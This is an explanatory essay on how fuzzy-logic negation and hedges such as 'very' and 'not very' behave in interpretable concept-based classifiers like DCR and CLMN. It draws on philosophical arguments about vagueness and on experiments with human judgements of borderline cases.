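| Yager, w = 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Gödel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | nowhere |

Any negation that returns the original value when applied twice is the standard negation, 1 − x, computed on a stretched scale. Yager's, for instance, raises x to the power w, subtracts the result from 1 and takes the w-th root. Choosing 1 − x therefore means assuming that a restaurant scored 0.5 is exactly as noisy as it is not noisy. This is correct if the score is a probability, because the probabilities of "noisy" and "not noisy" sum to 1. If the score is a truth degree, someone has to make sure that 0.5 marks the midpoint between noisy and not noisy, and the usual training on yes-or-no labels doesn't do that.

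Gödel's negation follows from a standard definition, though it looks odd. Logicians often take the degree of "if A then B" to be the highest degree z for which "A and z" is no truer than B. They then define "not A" as "if A then something completely false". If A has degree x, Łukasiewicz's "and" gives "not A" the degree 1 − x. With the minimum or the product as "and", z must be 0 whenever x is above 0, which gives Gödel's negation.

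### DCR's logic is only partly Gödel's

Barbiero and colleagues state that their experiments use the Gödel t-norm. DCR's "and" fits that t-norm, but its "not", 1 − x, and its "if a then b", max(1 − a, b), do not. Gödel's implication is instead 1 when a is no greater than b, and b otherwise.

The difference can reverse a prediction. In the earlier banana example, DCR gave the literal "not round" a value of 0.8 and the fruit a score of 0.7. If DCR used Gödel's own implication throughout, both numbers would be 0.1.

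For learning, one minus the truth degree is the sensible choice for DCR. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so under Gödel's negation "not round" would be false of every fruit, and gradient descent would get no signal because the negation is constant over all the sigmoid's outputs. The only harm comes from the name "Gödel", because anyone who checks a DCR rule with textbook Gödel logic will get the wrong answer.

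### "Noisy and not noisy"

In ordinary logic, "noisy and not noisy" is false for every restaurant. The table shows its truth degree under standard negation when "noisy" has degree 0.5.

| Statement | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| noisy and not noisy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| noisy or not noisy | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| noisy and noisy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

In classical logic, non-contradiction makes "A and not A" false, and excluded middle makes "A or not A" true. Idempotence makes "A and A" the same as "A", and distributivity makes "A and (B or C)" the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)". The minimum breaks the first two laws and keeps the others, Łukasiewicz's version does the reverse, and the product breaks all four. No other formula can keep all four. *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences* (Cremers and Kalvelyte, 2024) cites a 1980 proof by Dubois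 and Prade that excluded middle is incompatible with idempotence and distributivity together.

Without idempotence, a rule that requires two near-synonyms counts much the same fact twice. If a vocabulary contains both "noisy" and "loud", and a restaurant has a truth degree of 0.5 for each, the product gives "noisy and loud" a degree of 0.25 and Łukasiewicz's formula gives it 0, while the minimum gives it 0.5.

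### The argument against any function of degrees

In 1975 Hans Kamp and Kit Fine argued that choosing a different formula would not solve the problem. Suppose a man is tall to degree 0.5, so that "not tall" is also true to degree 0.5. "Tall and tall" should be as true as "tall", which is 0.5, while "tall and not tall" should be 0. But a function that takes only degrees as input receives the same pair, 0.5 and 0.5, in both cases, so it must give both sentences the same value.

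Replacing 1 − x with another negation doesn't help much. Any continuous negation falls from 1 to 0 as x rises from 0 to 1, so it equals x at some point, and the argument applies there. Gödel's negation avoids this because it is discontinuous, but it makes "not tall" false of everyone who is tall to even the slightest degree.

The argument's weak point is its premise that "tall and not tall" must be wholly false. In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) quotes Fine's entire defence of this premise, a single sentence beginning with "Surely", and finds that other philosophers offer little more.

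Cremers and Kalvelyte discuss a variant without this premise. Jim is tall to degree 0.5, and Tim, who is slightly shorter, is tall to degree, say, 0.49. "Tim is tall and Jim is tall" and "Tim is tall and Jim is not tall" again get the same value, 0.49 under the minimum. Yet the second sentence seems plainly false, since nobody can count the shorter man as tall and the taller man as not tall. The degrees don't record that the two judgements depend on each other, and I see no way for a function of the degrees to recover this dependence.

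### Sharpenings of a vague word

The main rival account, which logicians call supervaluation, leaves "not" as it is in ordinary logic and treats the word it applies to as vague. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, illustrate it with three admissible sharpenings of "tall", or reasonable exact cut-offs, at 177, 180 and 182 cm. "He is tall" is true of a man of 185 cm, who passes all three, false of a man of 170 cm, who passes none, and neither true nor false of a man of 179 cm, who passes only one. For the man of 179 cm, "tall and not tall" is false under every sharpening and therefore false, while "tall and tall" is neither true nor false, just like "tall".

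Supervaluationism has its own oddities. On this view, it is true that some exact height separates the tall from the rest, because there is such a height under every sharpening, although no particular height is the right one. Which cut-offs are admissible is also vague. A cut-off of 200 cm is clearly too high and one of 160 cm is clearly too low, but no sharp line divides the admissible cut-offs from the others.

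Sharpenings can also produce degrees, if a man's degree of tallness is the share of sharpenings on which he is tall. The man of 179 cm is then tall to degree 1/3 and not tall to degree 2/3, as 1 − x gives. On this account, no single formula works for "and". Cremers and Kalvelyte show that if "tall" has one unknown cut-off, the chance that two men both pass it is the minimum of their separate chances. The same reasoning gives 0 for "Tim is tall and Jim is not tall", and 0.5 − 0.49 = 0.01 for "Jim is tall and Tim is not tall". For unrelated words, such as "tall" and "rich", the cut-offs are presumably independent, and the product is right. On this view the standard "not" is sound, and the error comes from joining literals without considering how they are related.

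### What people say about borderline cases

Ripley tested the disputed premise on 149 students at the University of North Carolina. The students saw seven pairs of a circle and a square, with the circle far from the square in the first pair and touching it in the last. Each student rated one of four sentences for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The sentences were "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", a shorter form of it, and two "neither" sentences.

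Average agreement was just above 2 at the ends and peaked at 4.1 for the third pair, which appears to fit the minimum's prediction of half-truth in the middle. But students gave their highest ratings to different pairs, so the averages understate how strongly individuals agreed. Their highest ratings averaged 5.3, and the most common highest rating was 7, which was more than twice as common as any other. Only 14 of the 149 students rejected the sentence completely for every pair.

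Taking each person's highest rating exaggerates agreement somewhat, since random variation can only push a maximum up, but this is unlikely to explain why so many people fully agreed. The students also didn't seem to be using "near" in two senses, because they agreed just as much with "The circle both is and isn't near the square", where the word occurs once.

Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University a police line-up of five men between 5′4″ and 6′6″ tall. The students marked four statements about each man as true, false or "can't tell". The table gives the percentages for the borderline man, who was 5′11″.

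| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1 | 44.7 | 9.2 |
| He is not tall | 25.0 | 67.1 | 7.9 |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7 | 40.8 | 14.5 |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9 | 42.1 | 3.9 |

If a degree is the share of people who accept a statement, the first two rows give "tall" a degree of 0.46 and "not tall" a degree of 0.25, whereas 1 − x would give "not tall" 0.54. Many students denied that the man was tall but were unwilling to call him not tall.

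The third row is a problem for every t-norm, because a fuzzy "and" is never truer than either of its parts. Of the 34 students who called "tall and not tall" true, 11 had called both "tall" and "not tall" false. That is a small group, but no t-norm can reproduce their answers if "true" means a high degree and "false" means a low one.

Ratings on a continuous scale fit standard negation better. Sauerland (2011), in *Vagueness in language*, asked people to rate the truth of borderline sentences from 0 to 100. Two of the sentences, A and B, averaged 45 and 42, and their negations averaged 46 and 47. For each sentence, the two averages add up to about 90, close to the 100 that 1 − x requires. The next table compares the ratings for conjunctions with the values each formula gives for these averages.

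| Sentence | Rating | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and not A | 43 | 45 | 21 | 0 |
| B and not B | 47 | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| A and not B | 43 | 45 | 21 | 0 |
| B and not A | 26 | 42 | 19 | 0 |

Sauerland concludes that no function of truth degrees fits the ratings, because "B and not A" was rated far below "A and not A" although A and B were about equally true. Bob van Tiel disputes this in Snippets' *Special issue in honor of Uli Sauerland* (2019), arguing that the low rating for "B and not A" is strange on any theory, since "A and not B" was rated normally, and that taking the minimum of the two parts' degrees predicts the ratings of the two contradictions almost perfectly.

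Van Tiel then ran a larger test, in which 288 people judged sentences about circles of varying size and redness. He estimated the degrees of "big", "red" and their negations from the share of "true" answers and combined them by taking the minimum. The results correlated well with judgements of sentences such as "The circle is big and not red" (0.81), but poorly with judgements of "The circle is big and not big" (0.24). Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the minimum can only give a contradiction a degree between 0 and 0.5, and a narrow range tends to weaken correlations. Still, the standard "not" worked well for "big and not red", which has the form of an ordinary learned rule.

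Cremers and Kalvelyte found further evidence for the minimum. They recruited 295 people, who used sliders to rate how well a word such as "tall" applied to each of eight items, then rated sentences about several of the items at once. On borderline cases, the minimum predicted the second set of ratings best. All three formulas did about equally well for "A and B are tall", but with three items the product and Łukasiewicz's formula did worse than always guessing 0.5. But every sentence applied one word to several items, and in that case a single unknown cut-off also leads to the minimum. The experiment therefore can't show that the minimum suits rules that join different concepts.

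### Replies from defenders of degrees

Defenders of degrees can use the experiments to answer Kamp and Fine. If people don't hear "tall and not tall" as plainly false of a borderline man, then giving it a value of 0.5 is not a problem. But many people more than half agree with the sentence. Ripley considers two explanations. A 7 on the scale might express agreement that a sentence is half true, or the students might have been mistaken. Either is possible, but testing the first requires a better scale, and the second needs a reason why people make this mistake and not others.

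Some defenders of the theory doubt that such answers reveal what words mean. Students may know how to use "tall" and still not know what to say about a man of 5′11″, so they may improvise when they have to answer. If so, neither the unfavourable results nor the favourable ones are good evidence about the theory.

Another reply is that fuzzy logic has more than one "and". Łukasiewicz's logic contains both the minimum and his own t-norm, so "tall and tall" can be 0.5 under the minimum while "tall and not tall" is 0 under the t-norm. But anyone who gives this reply largely concedes Kamp and Fine's point, because something other than the degrees must then determine which "and" a sentence uses.

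Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, defends degrees with a definition of vagueness. As Williams (2011) summarises it in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of the book, a word is vague if things that are very similar in the relevant respects are always very similar in how truly it applies to them. Degrees satisfy this definition and a crisp cut-off violates it, since one millimetre can turn "tall" from false to true. In Smith's view, called fuzzy plurivaluationism, a vague word has many acceptable assignments of degrees and no uniquely correct one, an idea close to sharpenings. This answers the complaint that nobody could say why a man is tall to degree 0.5 and not 0.51. Cremers and Kalvelyte point out that it doesn't remove the problem of Tim and Jim, because the two sentences still have the same degree of truth under an assignment that gives Jim 0.5. Defenders can respond that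 "Tim is tall and Jim is not tall" sounds false because it can never be very true, so nobody has a reason to assert it.

Alxatib, Pagin and Sauerland (2012), in *Acceptable Contradictions*, keep degrees but give up the principle that only the degrees of the parts count. They compute a conjunction with the minimum and then rescale it to the range that a sentence of its form can reach:

value = (minimum − lowest possible)/(highest possible − lowest possible).

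"Tall and not tall" can reach at most 0.5, so its value doubles, making it wholly true of a man who is tall to degree 0.5. "Tall and tall" can reach 1, so its value for the same man stays at 0.5. This fits the students who fully accepted the contradiction and explains how a conjunction can be truer than its parts. The account also works for longer sentences. In an experiment the paper reports, 45.7% of participants accepted "Every blond man is either rich or tall and not tall" when the blond men were all of borderline height, compared with 12.8% when they were poor and of varied heights.

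Alxatib and Pelletier instead explain the answers by how people interpret sentences. Listeners normally take "tall" in its strongest sense, as tall under every sharpening, and do the same with "not tall", so they reject both for the man of 5′11″. In that sense "tall and not tall" could never be true, so listeners fall back on a weaker one, tall under some sharpenings and not under others, which means borderline. The same approach explains remarks like "He's not not tall, he's average". Under 1 − x, "not not tall" would have the same truth degree as "tall".

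### A negated concept with a middling score

For a single literal, 1 − x is a reasonable but imperfect translation of "not". The ratings roughly support it, and it is exact for probabilities. But people may read "not noisy" in a printed rule as a stronger claim than the formula makes, as the students did with "not tall".

When a truth degree is near 0.5, adding "not" makes little difference to the calculation. If a restaurant's truth degree for "noisy" is 0.45, its truth degree for "not noisy" is 0.55, so a rule generator could switch from one literal to the other and change the value by only 0.1. Yet "recommended if good food and noisy" and "recommended if good food and not noisy" look like opposite policies to a reader who can't see the truth degrees. A soft rule should therefore show the truth degree next to each literal.

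Each DCR rule uses a concept only once, so it can't contain "noisy and not noisy". But it can contain related concepts, so a form of Kamp and Fine's problem can still arise in a learned rule. If the vocabulary also has "quiet", and the concept predictor gives 0.5 to both "noisy" and "quiet" because the review hardly mentions sound, the minimum makes "noisy and quiet" true to degree 0.5. "Noisy and crowded" would be just as true if "crowded" had 0.5, although the first combination is practically impossible and the second is ordinary.

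Simplifying a soft formula can change its value far more than rewriting "exclusive or" did. In ordinary logic, "(good food and noisy) or (good food and not noisy)" reduces to "good food". For a restaurant with 0.9 for "good food" and 0.5 for "noisy", the short version gives 0.9, but the long one gives 0.5 under the minimum, 0.70 under the product and 0.8 under Łukasiewicz's formulas. Weighted rules avoid this problem. If each conjunction uses the product and adds one point per unit of truth, as in FLARE, the two conjunctions contribute 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, because the noise terms cancel out.

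## How "very", "somewhat" and "not very" change a truth degree

English has many descriptions between "noisy" and "not noisy". Most use a hedge, a word such as "very" or "somewhat" that changes how strongly a description applies. If hedges have formulas, as "not" does, a rule could recommend restaurants that are "not very noisy" without a separate concept for that description.

### Squares and square roots

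Zadeh proposed formulas for hedges such as "very" in a 1972 paper and summarised the approach a year later in *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems*. In the 1973 paper, "very" squares a truth degree, so a man who is old to degree 0.8 is very old to degree 0.64. The opposite operation, taking the square root, usually stands for "somewhat" or "more or less", although Zadeh (1973) calls it only "dilation" and connects "more or less" with another operation, which blurs the edges of a description.

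The table shows the results of these formulas for two truth degrees. The last column gives the values of x for which the phrase is more than half true.

| Phrase | Formula | x = 0.8 | x = 0.3 | Above 0.5 when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very x | x² | 0.64 | 0.09 | x > 0.71 |
| very very x | x⁴ | 0.41 | 0.01 | x > 0.84 |
| somewhat x | √x | 0.89 | 0.55 | x > 0.25 |
| not very x | 1 − x² | 0.36 | 0.91 | x < 0.71 |
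| very not x | (1 − x)² | 0.04 | 0.49 | x < 0.29 |

The order of "not" and "very" matters because "not very" denies a strong claim, while "very not" strengthens a denial. English doesn't allow "very not exact", but as Zadeh points out, "very inexact" has the same structure. Similarly, if "quiet" means "not noisy", a restaurant that is noisy to degree 0.3 is "not very noisy" to degree 0.91 but "very quiet" only to degree 0.49.

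In longer phrases, hedges and "not" apply first, then "and", then "or". Suppose the number 4, on a scale from 1 to 5, is small to degree 0.4 and large to degree 0.8. Then 4 is "not very small" to degree 0.84 and "not very very large" to degree 0.59. "And" takes the minimum of the two, so 4 is "not very small and not very very large" to degree 0.59.

Since x² is never greater than x for a truth degree x, "very noisy" is never truer than "noisy". Many fuzzy logics count "if A then B" as fully true whenever A is no truer than B, so in these logics "if very noisy, then noisy" is always fully true. It isn't always fully true under DCR's version of "if", max(1 − a, b), which makes it true only to degree 0.62 for a restaurant that is noisy to degree 0.62.

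Squaring leaves truth degrees of 0 and 1 unchanged, so a restaurant that is completely noisy is also completely "very noisy" and completely "very very noisy". The largest drop is at 0.5, which becomes 0.25.

If "and" multiplies degrees, "noisy and noisy" has degree x², the same as "very noisy". A rule that requires "noisy and loud" counts nearly the same fact twice, so it comes close to requiring "very noisy".

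### A hedge as a second threshold

Crisp rules can imitate "very" by raising a threshold instead of squaring the truth degree. If a system counts a restaurant as noisy when its truth degree is above 0.5, it can count it as very noisy when the degree is above 0.71, the square root of 0.5. A threshold can also imitate any other hedge whose formula rises steadily with the truth degree, because once the result is rounded to true or false, only the point where the formula crosses 0.5 matters. Designers can choose that point directly or learn it from data.

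"Sort of" needs both a lower and an upper threshold. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, observes that a really tall man is not "sort of tall", and quotes a formula of Zadeh's that accounts for this. If x is the degree to which a man is tall, the formula's value is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 0.83 when x is 0.5. After rounding, "sort of tall" holds when x is between 0.25 and 0.75.

A second threshold is meaningful only if the score measures how noisy a restaurant is. If the score is the probability that the restaurant counts as noisy, a threshold of 0.71 selects restaurants that are more certain to be noisy, but not necessarily noisier. A review that complains of "a little noise every evening" might produce a score of 0.95 because "noisy" clearly applies, even though nobody would call the place very noisy.

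### Hedges that select criteria

Some hedges depend on which kinds of criteria a thing meets for belonging to a category, rather than on a truth degree. Lakoff distinguishes four kinds: definitional, primary (important but not definitional), secondary, and characteristic but incidental. Different hedges select different kinds.

| Hedge | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| technically | the definition fits, but some primary criterion doesn't | Richard Nixon is technically a Quaker |
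| strictly speaking | the definition and the primary criteria fit | strictly speaking, a whale is a mammal |
| loosely speaking | secondary criteria fit, but the more important ones don't all fit | loosely speaking, a whale is a fish |
| regular | only incidental traits fit | the swimmer Esther Williams is a regular fish |

"Strictly speaking, Nixon is a Quaker" is false in Lakoff's judgement, because Nixon lacked the religious and ethical views characteristic of Quakers.

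No function of a single truth degree can represent "technically". In one of Lakoff's formulas, its degree is the minimum of two numbers: how well the definition fits, and 1 minus how well the primary criteria fit. Suppose one person fits the definition of a Quaker to degree 1 and the primary criteria to degree 0.2, and another fits them to degrees 0.2 and 1. If the overall degree is the minimum of the definition and primary-criteria degrees, both people are Quakers to degree 0.2. But the first is "technically a Quaker" to degree 0.8 and the second to degree 0, whereas a function of the overall degree alone would give both people the same result.

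The evidence consists of Lakoff's judgments of example sentences, not an experiment, and the paper calls its account of these hedges inadequate. But the argument doesn't depend on the details, since it requires only two cases with equal degrees and different criteria. Even "very" can work this way, as two presidents may be "very similar" by being closer in the same respects or by being alike in more respects.

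A learned rule can still express "technically" if the vocabulary contains the criteria as separate concepts. For "technically a Quaker", the rule would be "belongs to a Quaker meeting and not shares Quaker views", an ordinary conjunction with a negated literal.

### Squaring or shifting

Lakoff also objects to squaring as an account of "very". A man can be absolutely tall without being absolutely very tall, but under squaring both descriptions become fully true at the same height. Lakoff therefore suggests shifting the curve that relates height to truth degree, in addition to squaring, so that "very tall" reaches each degree at a greater height.

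The next table compares Lakoff's rough personal estimates for American men with the results of squaring and of a two-inch shift. The shift gives a man the degree of "tall" of someone two inches shorter.

| Height | Tall | Very tall, estimated | Squared | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5′5″ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 5′7″ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 5′9″ | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 5′11″ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
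| 6′1″ | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| 6′3″ | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 6′5″ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shift fits these estimates better, especially for the tallest men. But the estimates are one linguist's intuitions, and the paper gives two different values for 5′11″, 0.3 in the text and 0.5 in the table.

Squaring needs only the truth degree, whereas shifting needs the height itself. Men of 6′3″ and 6′5″ are both tall to degree 1, so a rule that receives only this degree must give them the same score for "very tall". A concept predictor that ends in a sigmoid partly avoids this problem. Its scores never quite reach 1, and the shift can be made by subtracting a constant from the sigmoid's input. Subtracting 0.88 moves the threshold to 0.71, just as squaring does. It turns 0.8 into 0.62 and 0.3 into 0.15, compared with 0.64 and 0.09 for squaring. Only precise measurements can show which of two such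 similar formulas people follow.

### Experiments with squares and spinners

*A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language* (Hersh and Caramazza, 1976) compared the two accounts using twelve black squares with sides from 4 to 48 inches. Nineteen students at Johns Hopkins University saw each square for one second and answered "yes" or "no" when asked if a phrase such as "large", "very large" or "not very large" applied to it. Each student judged every combination of square and phrase twice, with 13 phrases in all. The share of "yes" answers served as the truth degree.

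Shifting the curve reproduced the answers for "very" with a typical error of 0.061. Raising the degrees to a power did slightly worse, with an error of 0.074, even though the researchers chose the best-fitting power instead of always squaring. Hersh and Caramazza also point out that repeated squaring should make the curves steeper, but the curves for "large", "very large" and "very very large" were about equally steep. The best shift was about two steps in the series of squares for "very" and one more for "very very".

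Group averages can produce this pattern even if nobody thinks in degrees. If each student has their own sharp cut-off for "large" and a higher one for "very large", the share of "yes" answers forms a gradual curve, and "very" shifts it. Hersh and Caramazza therefore tested four more students individually over five days and asked how confident they were in each answer. A shift again described "very" well for three of them. The fourth treated the phrases as neighbouring categories, so the squares that best fitted "very very small" were "small" only to degree 0.56.

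A later experiment reached the opposite conclusion. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, showed 20 graduate students pairs of spinners, each partly yellow. For a phrase such as "likely" or "very likely", the students indicated which spinner's chance of landing on yellow it described better, and by how much. The researchers used these comparisons to build a separate curve for each person and phrase, because they considered averages across people meaningless.

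For ten students, the curve for the plain word rose or fell steadily. Rapoport and colleagues subtracted each of these students' "very" curve from the plain one and examined the shape of the difference. Seven of the differences agreed with Zadeh's power formula, none agreed with a shift, and three agreed with neither.

The test was biased against shifting, however. The researchers assumed that a shift makes the difference between the two curves constant, which is true only if the curves are straight lines. In the height table, the difference between "tall" and its shifted version rises from 0.1 at 5′5″ to 0.25 in the middle and falls to 0 at 6′5″. Squaring produces a similar rise and fall. The researchers had also scaled every curve to a maximum of 1, which forces the difference to zero at one end, so a constant difference was possible only if "very" had no effect.

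Squaring fits the other ten students less well. Their curves for the plain word peaked in the middle of the range, as if a chance of 95% were too high to be merely "probable". But for nearly all the students, the curve for the phrase with "very" rose or fell steadily towards the extreme. No power of a peaked curve can have this shape, because powers preserve the order of the degrees. A shift could produce it by moving the peak to the end of the range, but Rapoport and colleagues didn't test this. For these students, "very probable" doesn't imply "probable" in the way squaring requires.

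The same study found no consistent effect for "rather". Rapoport and colleagues suggest that it weakens a phrase for some people, strengthens it for others and means nothing to the rest. They advise against using it in practical systems.

The meaning of "not very" also seems to depend on how many phrases a person judges. When the 19 students judged all 13 phrases, their answers for "not very large" were close to 1 minus those for "very large", as Zadeh's formula requires. In another experiment by Hersh and Caramazza, each student judged only one phrase, with 10 to 13 students per phrase. There, "not very large" was not the opposite of "very large" and meant something like "sort of small", whereas under the formula the smallest square is the best example of "not very large". Judging many related phrases may have led the first group to treat the words as logical operators. Someone who reads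 a single printed rule is probably more like the second group.

### What a learned rule can express

DCR gives each concept a role and a relevance, but no hedge. With DCR's minimum and maximum formulas, these two numbers can't replace "very", because no values of them put a concept's contribution to the conjunction above 0.5 when the concept has degree 0.8 and below 0.5 when it has degree 0.6. The rule generator could use information in the embeddings to write different rules for the two inputs, but then the distinction between "noisy" and "very noisy" would be in the generator and not in any rule a person can read.

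A trainable hedge would be easy to add. A rule could use cᵃ in place of the truth degree c, with the exponent a adjusted by gradient descent. An exponent of 2 would mean "very", and 0.5 would mean "somewhat". But an exponent of 0 turns every positive degree into 1, which removes the concept from a conjunction, so the exponent would also act as the concept's relevance. A reader who saw "noisy" with an exponent of 0.5 couldn't tell whether the restaurant should be somewhat noisy or whether noise has only half its normal importance.

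FLARE multiplies the conditions of a rule, so it could express "very" by repeating a condition, but Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez disable repeated conditions. FLARE relies on its ordered labels instead. In the income example, "very young" is the label below "young" and isn't computed from it.

FLARE treats "very young" and "young" as alternatives, as did the student who saw neighbouring categories. A person's degrees for all the age labels add up to 1, so someone who is completely "very young" is "young" to degree 0, and "very young" no longer implies "young". Conditions with "at most" or "at least" restore the implication, because "young or younger" adds the degrees of both labels and is always at least as true as "very young". "Young or older" has the same degree as "not very young" under standard negation.

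The labels' boundaries can also move, so the labels work more like shifting than squaring. With seven labels, FLARE initially divides the training examples into 13 groups of equal size. Seven groups each belong fully to one label, and the six between them are transitions. At first, "very young" applies fully to the youngest thirteenth of the people in the data, then fades out with age across the next thirteenth. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez name labels by their position when no better name is available, so the words needn't match ordinary usage. In a table of schoolchildren, for example, the highest age label might begin at 16.

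Ordered labels need a quantity that varies by degrees, such as age or working hours. The image tests lack one because their concept annotations are only true or false. To learn a rule about very noisy restaurants, a designer would need a measurement such as decibels, or annotators who grade the noise.

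## Negated and qualified phrases in text classifiers

Text, unlike tables and photographs, can itself contain negations and hedges. A doctor may describe a patient's pain as "not severe", and a diner may call a restaurant "a bit loud". In *CLMN*, Yang (2025) proposes fuzzy rules over concepts to handle negation in text, and gives "not severe" as an example of what earlier concept models fail to capture.

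### Two places for a "not"

A text classifier can handle negation in the concept predictor or in the rule. Given the sentence "the pain is not severe", the concept predictor should assign "severe pain" a low truth degree. The rule receives only that degree and can negate the concept, as in "send home if not severe pain". Either kind of "not" can occur without the other. For example, "the pain is mild" contains no negation, but it makes the literal "not severe pain" true.

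The concept predictor has to work out which word a "not" in the text applies to. If it only detected words, "the pain is severe but not constant" and "the pain is constant but not severe" would both score high on "severe", "constant" and "negation". A fixed rule over these three scores must treat both patients alike, whatever formulas it uses. A rule generator with access to embeddings could tell them apart, but the distinction would then be in the generator rather than the rule, as with "very".

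### CLMN's polarity and relevance

CLMN (Concept Language Model Network) uses a pretrained language model such as BERT to turn a review into a vector. A concept layer then estimates the probabilities that each topic, such as food or noise, is positive, negative or unknown. CLMN also computes a concept embedding for each topic with the mixing formula of Concept Embedding Models. That formula has one vector for "present" and one for "absent", so "unknown" has no vector of its own.

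For each class, two small networks process every embedding. The polarity network should output a number near 1 if the concept supports the class and near 0 if it counts against it. The relevance network should output a high number if the concept matters. These networks closely resemble DCR's role and relevance networks, but Yang combines their outputs differently:

class score = minimum over all concepts of max(1 − polarity, relevance).

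CLMN's formula does not include the concept's truth degree, which DCR compares with the role to determine whether the literal holds for the input. CLMN's formula only requires every concept with positive polarity to be relevant.

A concept with polarity near 0 should count against a class, but it contributes nearly 1 to the minimum and so can't lower the class's score. A concept with high polarity and low relevance contributes nearly 0, so it can bring the score down to nearly 0 even though it is unimportant.

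The next table applies both formulas to a made-up restaurant with good food, a lot of noise and a short menu. The class is "recommended".

| Concept | Truth degree | Polarity or role | Relevance | Contribution in CLMN | Contribution in DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good food | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| noisy | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| wide menu | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

DCR gives the restaurant 0.2 because it is noisy. CLMN gives it 0.3 because of the menu, which hardly matters. If the truth degree of "noisy" fell to 0.1 and the other numbers stayed the same, DCR's score would rise to 0.9 and CLMN's would remain at 0.3.

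In practice the other numbers would probably change too, because quiet and noisy restaurants have different embeddings. The two networks could learn to output high polarity and low relevance for "noisy" whenever a restaurant is loud, which would lower the score. The predictions might then be accurate, but the polarity would no longer show whether noise counts for or against the class.

The formula may be a misprint. Yang cites DCR as an inspiration. The paper's formula for the total training loss also seems to contain a mistake, since its term for the rule repeats the loss for the final label. If CLMN actually uses DCR's formula, both oddities disappear.

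A separate linear layer, not the rule, decides the final label, using features computed from the original text vector and the concept embeddings together. Yang added this layer because a classifier that relied on the rule alone would perform badly.

### "Not noise" in a loud restaurant

*CLMN* uses the example of a review with the phrases "food was good", "loud" and "not filling for the price". Its public code repository gives this example a rating of four out of five and a rule that begins "food and not noise and not price".

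Here "not noise" means that the noise was bad, because "noise" is a rating and a loud restaurant gets a negative one. Most people would take it to mean that the restaurant was quiet. Both negated literals record complaints, though the diner used "not" only about the price. The concept predictor had already turned that phrase into a negative score before the rule used it. A clearer rule would say "good food, bad noise level, bad price".

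Yang tested CLMN on an enlarged version of CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews. People had annotated the reviews for food, ambiance, service and noise. ChatGPT labelled further reviews and proposed more concepts, such as cleanliness. The table gives accuracy in percent. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes text word by word.

| Language model | Without CLMN | CLMN's final label | CLMN's rule | CLMN's concepts |
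|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5 | 69.3 | 65.4 | 85.9 |
| RoBERTa | 71.2 | 71.6 | 64.7 | 87.5 |
| GPT-2 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| LSTM | 47.5 | 47.2 | 38.1 | 75.7 |

The final label is about as accurate as the language model's own prediction, but the rule is one to nine points less accurate than the final label. Yang interprets the gap for BERT as a sign that the concepts can't fully explain some of the labels.

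A second experiment with BERT switched parts of the training on and off.

| Trained on | Final label | Rule | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| final label only | 68.6 | 8.4 | 71.8 |
| final label and concepts | 69.6 | 19.6 | 87.3 |
| final label and rule | 67.5 | 67.3 | 26.5 |
| all three | 69.3 | 65.4 | 85.9 |

The rule was most accurate when almost three quarters of the concept predictions were wrong. Random guessing among positive, negative and unknown would get only two thirds wrong. A rule can therefore reach 67% accuracy even when its concepts don't mean what their names suggest, so its accuracy is no evidence that CLMN handles a phrase like "not severe" correctly. This would be unsurprising for a formula without truth degrees, but DCR's formula would allow it too, because DCR's roles also come from embeddings.

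None of the experiments isolates negated phrases. They include no medical texts, and every accuracy is an average over all the reviews. A direct test would use pairs of reviews that differ only in a "not", and check whether the concept score changes and whether the rule's output changes with it.

### "Not good" and "bad"

The Memory Reasoner's version of CEBaB also distinguishes good, bad and unknown, but it makes each a separate concept, which gives twelve concepts for the four topics. A negated literal then covers two possibilities. For example, "not good" means that the review either rates the topic as bad or doesn't mention it.

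| What the review says about the service | "good" | "not good" | "bad" | "not bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| praises it | true | false | false | true |
| criticises it | false | true | true | false |
| doesn't mention it | false | true | false | true |

The learned rules in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* rely heavily on negated literals. One rule for a positive review requires that the food and the ambiance are not bad and that the review doesn't mention noise. A text that says nothing about the restaurant would satisfy it. One rule for a negative review has the same conditions and also requires that the service is not good, so every review that satisfies the negative rule also satisfies the positive one.

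For example, a review that says only "The food was wonderful" satisfies both rules, because it doesn't mention the service. If the negative rule required "bad" service, this review would not satisfy it. The model can still give the right answer, but only if its selector picks suitable rules. The paper explains the negative rule as saying that a review can be negative if the service is not good, which a reader could easily take to mean bad service. "Service bad or not mentioned" would be a better translation.

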